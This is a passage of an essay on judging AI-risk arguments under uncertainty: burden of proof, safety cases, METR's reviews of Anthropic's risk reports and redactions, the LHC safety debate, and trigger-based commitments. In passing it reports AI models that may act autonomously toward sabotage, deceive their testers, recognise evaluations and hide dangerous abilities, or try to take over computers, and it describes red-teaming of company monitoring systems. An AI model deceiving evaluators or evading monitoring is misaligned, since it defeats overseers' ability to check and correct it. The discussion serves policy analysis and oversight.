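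Many weak considerations can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent. Five independent observations, each twice as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't, raise a 10% probability of danger to 78%. If all five are the same observation reported by different people, they raise it only to 18%. A worried reader who counts a survey, an open letter and three interviews, all from the same group of researchers, is probably closer to the second case, as is a sceptic who counts five columnists repeating that predictions of doom always fail.

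### When to trust the model more

A model deserves more weight than judgement when it has correctly predicted smaller events of the same kind. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a model that forecasts great disasters also gets the frequency of minor ones right, as astronomers can with small asteroids. They also recommend that other people repeat the calculation independently, and that one team try to show the danger is real while another assesses it neutrally. Models with well-measured inputs are especially useful for very small or fast-growing quantities, because people's intuitions about these are poor. Few people could guess without a calculation that a mistake about yearly growth would change Cotra's forecast date more than a tenfold mistake about the brain's computing power.

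Judgement deserves more weight when the answer depends on an input the modeller guessed, as with the assumed acceleration in the *AI 2027* timelines model, or when the model leaves out a factor its critics think decisive. It also deserves more weight when the model's errors are likely to run in one direction. Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect Cotra's date to be too late, whereas the reviewers of the WASH-1400 reactor study had no reason to expect its errors to run either way.

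But the person making the judgement also needs some track record. One commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* retells the story of a retired engineer who finds the fault in a machine, marks the place with chalk, and bills $5 for the chalk mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. The commenter compares Cotra's long report to the chalk mark and Yudkowsky's experience to the knowledge. The company could tell the engineer was right because younger engineers unscrewed the marked plate and found the problem. People who claim similar insight into superintelligence can't yet offer that proof, although a good forecast about AI's arrival is a start.

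Sometimes neither the model nor the judgement deserves much weight. Another commenter had to estimate the market for carbon fibre in cars ten years ahead, and found that reasonable assumptions gave estimates that differed by a factor of more than a thousand. The commenter persuaded their bosses not to publish a number, and instead gave readers a chart of how the market might develop and what to do in each case.

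## Who must supply the argument, and what to do without it

The commenter who couldn't estimate the carbon-fibre market could leave the number out. A government deciding whether a company may release a powerful AI system has no such option, because allowing the release and forbidding it both have consequences. When nobody can produce a good argument, the side with the burden of proof loses, because it was the side that had to supply one.

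### The people who want restrictions

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of argument on anyone who wants the state to restrict AI. AI as Normal Technology starts from a principle of liberal democracy, that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops a company from releasing an open model restricts both the company and everyone who would have used the model. It owes them a reason they could accept, and a forecaster's unexplained estimate of 10% doesn't meet that standard. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for less justification when a policy restricts people less, as with preparing for economic disruption.

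The principle protects people from the state but not from each other. If a company builds something that might kill its neighbours, the neighbours haven't agreed to the risk, and "this is safe enough" is also a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A defender of the principle can answer that governments have unusual power to compel people, so they should be especially careful to avoid mistakes. This is a good reason to expect governments to explain themselves, but it doesn't make government inaction neutral.

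Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. They give no estimate and leave the argument for a later essay. One of their readers objected that if nobody can say how likely extinction is, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that a policy makes it more likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that someone can know that removing a smoke alarm makes a house more dangerous without knowing how often houses burn down. But that person knows what a smoke alarm does. Narayanan and Kapoor would need a similar account of how restrictions raise the risk, and a reason to think this outweighs any protection that restrictions provide. Until they supply both, their claim that restrictions raise the risk should carry no more weight than the forecasts they reject. Their argument about legitimacy doesn't depend on that claim.

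Another reader pointed out that evaluating a policy requires an estimate of what it would change. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their products controllable. A high probability of disaster despite those efforts would be a reason to look for better ones, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities of doom are useless for policy. But such probabilities don't show how much a given restriction would reduce the risk. People who propose a restriction and people who predict that it will backfire should both estimate its effect.

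### The people who dismiss a warning

Price, who thinks the worst dangers deserve attention even at low probabilities, puts the burden of argument on those who want to set a warning aside. He borrows an example from Douglas, in which an emergency room treats many people with harmless chest pain as possible heart attack patients because missing a real heart attack is so much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts make the opposite choice, letting some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. In both cases, the burden falls on the side whose mistake would do more damage. He complained that the editors behind the *Nature* editorial could not have had the expertise to rule the danger out.

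The example of the courts fits Narayanan and Kapoor's position at least as well as Price's. Prosecutors bear the burden of proof because the state is seeking to take away somebody's liberty, and a ban would also take away liberty. Price's rule, like his low bar, is better suited to deciding whether to investigate a danger.

Pascal's mugger could also use the rule to shift the burden of proof. Price relies on experts to guard against this. He advises people to listen to them, especially when their message is unwelcome, and to ignore attacks on their motives unless these affect their credibility. He admits that major AI researchers disagree, but he asks more of those who are not worried. He thinks they should estimate how likely they are to be wrong, then consider whether they are as certain as such a large risk requires.

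### The people who create the danger

In aviation and nuclear power, an organisation that wants to operate something dangerous has to make a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) wants researchers who claim that an AI system is safe to argue in the same way, with stronger evidence where a failure would be more severe or harder to reverse. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie doesn't suggest this target for AI, because AI lacks the accident records and well-defined failures needed to calculate such a figure.

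The developer should do this job for good practical reasons. It has the system, the test results and the staff who understand them. It also profits from the release and can decide against it. Some developers have voluntarily accepted part of the burden. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with a review by METR and an internal review that Hubinger co-wrote.

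The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives another example. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after tests failed to rule out that the models could help novices make biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the models would give such help, but the companies treated their own failure to show safety as reason enough to act.

This approach risks setting a standard that no developer can meet. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can establish that a general-purpose AI is safe, and so asks for records that outsiders can inspect and challenge, not a guarantee. A regulator who insisted on a guarantee would in effect impose a ban, and would make much the same mistake as a critic who won't listen to any warning without a complete model of extinction. Navaie also warns that passing a test may be evidence that an AI is deceiving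 its testers, but this is true only if dangerous systems pass more often than safe ones.

Current practice is far from a proper safety case. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found that nine seriously discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent replication, audit or attempted refutation of its main claim. Because the sample was so small, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as about 28%. Navaie also classified all the papers alone.

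These three positions conflict less once they are matched to different decisions.

| Decision | Who should supply the argument | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to investigate a warning | Those who want to ignore it | Somebody investigates |
| Whether to release a system that could do irreversible harm | Its developer | The release waits |
| Whether to ban a technology for everyone | The government | There is no ban |

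Narayanan and Kapoor could object to the middle row, because a law that delays a release is itself a restriction. The government must justify that law, but it can do so without estimating the probability of extinction. It needs to show that such systems can do serious harm, that people outside the company would suffer it, and that the company holds most of the evidence. Drug regulators keep new medicines off the market without first proving that each one is harmful, because some earlier medicines turned out to be. The record for AI is much shorter, but it includes the attack on Hugging Face. People can argue about whether that record is long enough, but that is an easier question than whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 10%.

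### When only the company has the evidence

A developer with the burden of proof also chooses what the public sees. METR (2025) compared the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report and found the redactions justified on balance. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report had not adequately supported its conclusion about AI automating research. METR then published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

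On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's next report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it called the report "far from adequate" as a basis for confidently ruling out misalignment. It agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

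An argument from limited abilities stops working when the abilities grow, so this review is a weaker endorsement than its conclusion alone might suggest. METR's next assessment examined how fast those abilities were growing. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to interviews and to results from unreleased models. It estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it was very unsure of this figure. It also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the comparison period might have been unusually slow.

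Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and METR conceded that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted this drawback in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

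A sceptic of runaway AI progress, quoted in Mother Jones, said that METR's report "is missing too much". Critics also doubted that METR could hold Anthropic to account while depending on its cooperation. OpenAI soon published richer data about its own research and found only a small acceleration on a similar measure. This makes it harder to generalise from Anthropic to the whole industry, but it doesn't refute METR, because the two companies may be progressing at different speeds.

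The alarmed reaction was just as strong. Kokotajlo wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry" and now expected an intelligence explosion in 2027. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), was less surprised. He thought people should already have believed the insiders who kept saying the situation was grim. But he regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. METR had seen no major bottleneck for the next twelve months, but its view had changed several times during the work and it had little confidence in the conclusion. A reader would need the redacted analysis most to decide between Zvi and the sceptics. Cotra, who now works at METR, also wanted far more and better evidence made public.

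The redacted evidence still deserves some weight. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so wishful thinking or habit is a less likely explanation for its conclusion. Anthropic had also published a figure of 1.7 times with one of its models, and METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. But readers can't check how well METR weighed what it saw, so they should change their views less than if they had seen the evidence themselves.

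### What outsiders can fairly ask for

McCandlish's reason for secrecy applies to how Anthropic is speeding up its research, but not obviously to everything that bears on how dangerous the results are. Outsiders can fairly ask a company to publish its conclusion, the steps of its argument and a description of each kind of evidence it has withheld. They can also ask it to show the full version to a reviewer who is free to say whether the withheld parts would change the conclusion. Navaie proposes a four-level scheme for such disclosure, to protect dangerous information and trade secrets without keeping everything from everyone.

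This is possible in at least some cases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR could state that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. The report assessed the risk from AI agents used inside the companies, a subject they can probably discuss with less danger of helping a competitor.

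The reviewer should also tell the public about its ties to the companies it reviews. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. It disclosed that one author of the November assessment had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and said that its new rules would require such a person to step aside. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Readers can take these facts into account because METR published them. METR still needs each company's permission to conduct a review, which is a larger problem that readers can do little about.

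Nobody should ask outsiders for evidence that only a company has. A critic can reasonably expect an academic who warns about AI to explain a mechanism and respond to objections, but not to produce the test results of an unreleased model. The same is true of an academic who thinks the danger is exaggerated. If Anthropic holds the missing measurement, we can't infer anything about the risk from its absence in either academic's argument.

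### How a judge can assess the assessors

Access to the evidence is not enough for someone who can't understand it. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson (2017) considers a judge asked to stop an experiment that might destroy the planet. His main example is the Large Hadron Collider at the CERN laboratory. The judge can't check the physics, and almost everyone who could check it has some connection with the experiment. By CERN's own count, half the world's particle physicists do research there. All five members of CERN's 2008 safety group worked in its theory division, and Giddings, who co-wrote the main supporting paper, was expecting a visiting position at the laboratory.

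The calculation also needed facts that the collider might help to discover, such as the number of dimensions of space and time. Under Giddings and Mangano's analysis, a black hole would take billions of years to threaten the Earth if there are nine or more dimensions, but perhaps only 300,000 years if there are five.

Johnson advises the judge to consider what the people who made the assessment stand to gain, how their community treats disagreement, and how many choices they had to make. He notes that no amount of bias would make a physicist believe that 2 + 2 = 5, but a long argument with many optional assumptions gives bias more room to affect the conclusion.

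A judge can find plenty of evidence in the history of the collider debate. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two teams showed in 2001 that this one might. A CERN group answered in 2003 that any black holes would evaporate, and in 2004 a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned whether they would. CERN then commissioned the work that led to the argument from white dwarfs. Physicists kept concluding that the collider was safe, but for different reasons. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on the safety review, later called the result of such reviews a "foregone conclusion".

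The wording also became stronger as it passed from one group to the next. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The safety group wrote of "no conceivable danger", and a CERN committee then described the group's report as proof. CERN's chief science officer told a reporter that officials had instructions to say the probability was zero rather than very small.

A judge can also notice when experts answer a different worry from the one in front of them. The collider's critics had described a particular way it might make black holes. One physicist joked that quantum mechanics allows a minuscule chance of the collider producing dragons, but the joke addresses only the claim that anything is possible, which the critics hadn't made.

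Some of this has an innocent explanation. Scientists ought to change their arguments when theories change, and Ellis said that each new worry had come back to the same reassuring evidence from cosmic rays. Johnson himself says none of it shows that the collider was dangerous. Under the rule for model error, his method helps a judge estimate the chance that the safety argument is unsound, but the judge still needs another way to estimate the chance of disaster if it is. If a court stopped every experiment whose assessors had something to gain, it would stop most large experiments in physics.

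Johnson's other test compares what experts say about their own work with what they say elsewhere. The physicist Lisa Randall wrote that financial regulators should worry about unlikely events if the harm would be great enough, and that experts in finance have conflicts of interest. Yet she was content to rely on physicists about the collider, though she admitted she didn't quite know how to deal with the limits of doing so.

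This test works on AI companies. The safety policy Anthropic adopted in 2026 lists what the company will do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting the second list if others don't. The company has an ordinary commercial reason, since a developer that slows down alone may fall behind. But a judge could infer that Anthropic doesn't believe its own promises would be enough if every company made the same ones.

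Johnson applies his tests to people who want to run an experiment. A fair judge would also apply them to people who want to stop it, since they may have written books about the danger or raised money to fight it.

### Waiting or acting too early

Unlike a judge, who eventually has to rule, a government can often wait for more evidence. But both waiting and acting early can do harm, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". They add that waiting has become less informative because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed before release. Uuk and colleagues rated the existing experiments and found that there may also be no responsible way to test the most dangerous properties realistically.

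The earlier example of a precaution that costs 2% of what is at stake and halves the risk shows how the two costs compare. The risk is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. Taking the precaution at once gains 0.75% of the stake on average, and waiting for perfect evidence gains 1.5% if the danger waits too. But suppose a share *s* of the risk falls within the waiting period. A later precaution protects people only from what remains, so the average gain from waiting is

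½ × [5% × (1 − *s*) − 2%] = 1.5% − 2.5% × *s*.

Waiting is better only if *s* is below 30%. Someone who thinks most of the danger is decades away should wait, and someone who expects it within a year or two should not, even if they agree about everything else.

The answer changes if the government can cancel the precaution when the evidence arrives, after spending only a quarter of the cost. Acting at once gains 3% if the risk is high and loses at most 0.5% if it is low, an average gain of at least 1.25%. Waiting is better only if less than about a tenth of the risk falls within the waiting period. So a government can make early action much easier to justify by giving a law an expiry date, provided it lets the law expire.

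### Policies that don't depend on the estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Such policies are easier to justify under the threshold formula. If a precaution brings a benefit *B* even when there is no danger, the threshold falls from *C*/(*rL*) to (*C* − *B*)/(*rL*). Once *B* is as large as *C*, the precaution is worth taking however small the risk.

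Repairing vulnerable software is a good example, because it protects people from ordinary criminals and would also help against an AI trying to take over computers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in a statement included in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held back their general release until June. In the meantime it gave them to selected partners, who used them to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

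The reader who accused Narayanan and Kapoor of one-sided uncertainty also made the good point that if policies have to help when the risk is negligible, they should help enough when it is high too. Fixing software, for example, might remove only a small part of a 10% risk. A rule that allowed only policies that help when the risk is negligible would also exclude fire insurance, which is a waste of money for anyone whose house doesn't burn down.

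### Policies that produce evidence

Governments can also pay for evidence or require it. This needs little justification by Price's standard, since it restricts people much less than a ban does. METR staff have spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has also promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's. But the companies agreed to all of this voluntarily and could withdraw. Laws that require independent audits, which some American states have begun to pass, would make the evidence less dependent on the companies' goodwill.

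A call for more research can also be a way of doing nothing, as it was with tobacco. To guard against this, a government can decide in advance what it will do if the evidence hasn't arrived by a certain date. If a company is withholding the evidence, the default should go against the company, so that it doesn't profit from the delay.

### Commitments with a trigger

An if-then commitment is a promise to act in a specified way if a particular observation occurs. It suits people who disagree about the probability of danger, because anyone who thinks the observation will never occur should expect never to have to act on the promise. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and many of these frameworks rely on such thresholds for action. Most of the measures remain voluntary.

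Anthropic's record shows how easily a voluntary commitment can weaken. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time it had a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when such a model came out in May 2025, the company had not published everything it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and later that its current policy did state which abilities would require the fourth level. That policy did not include the detailed warning signs mentioned in the original promise. The 2026 policy went further and dropped the commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility.

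A threshold written in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong thing, so there is a case for letting companies revise it. But Zvi calls the new policy a plan rather than a set of commitments because Anthropic can change it at any time, and outsiders can't rely on it when deciding what other precautions they need. A reasonable compromise would let a company revise a threshold only with public notice and before it has been met.

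Someone outside the company must also be able to tell whether the trigger has been met. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. After reading METR's November assessment, Cotra said it looked as if the company had already crossed that threshold. Five days after METR published the assessment, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Including expectations means a trigger is met earlier, but it also brings back the informal judgement that a clear observation was meant to replace.

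A trigger must also leave enough time to respond. If a company chose a threshold in 2024 to give itself a year to prepare before its models became dangerous, and progress has since doubled in speed, the same threshold now leaves it about six months.
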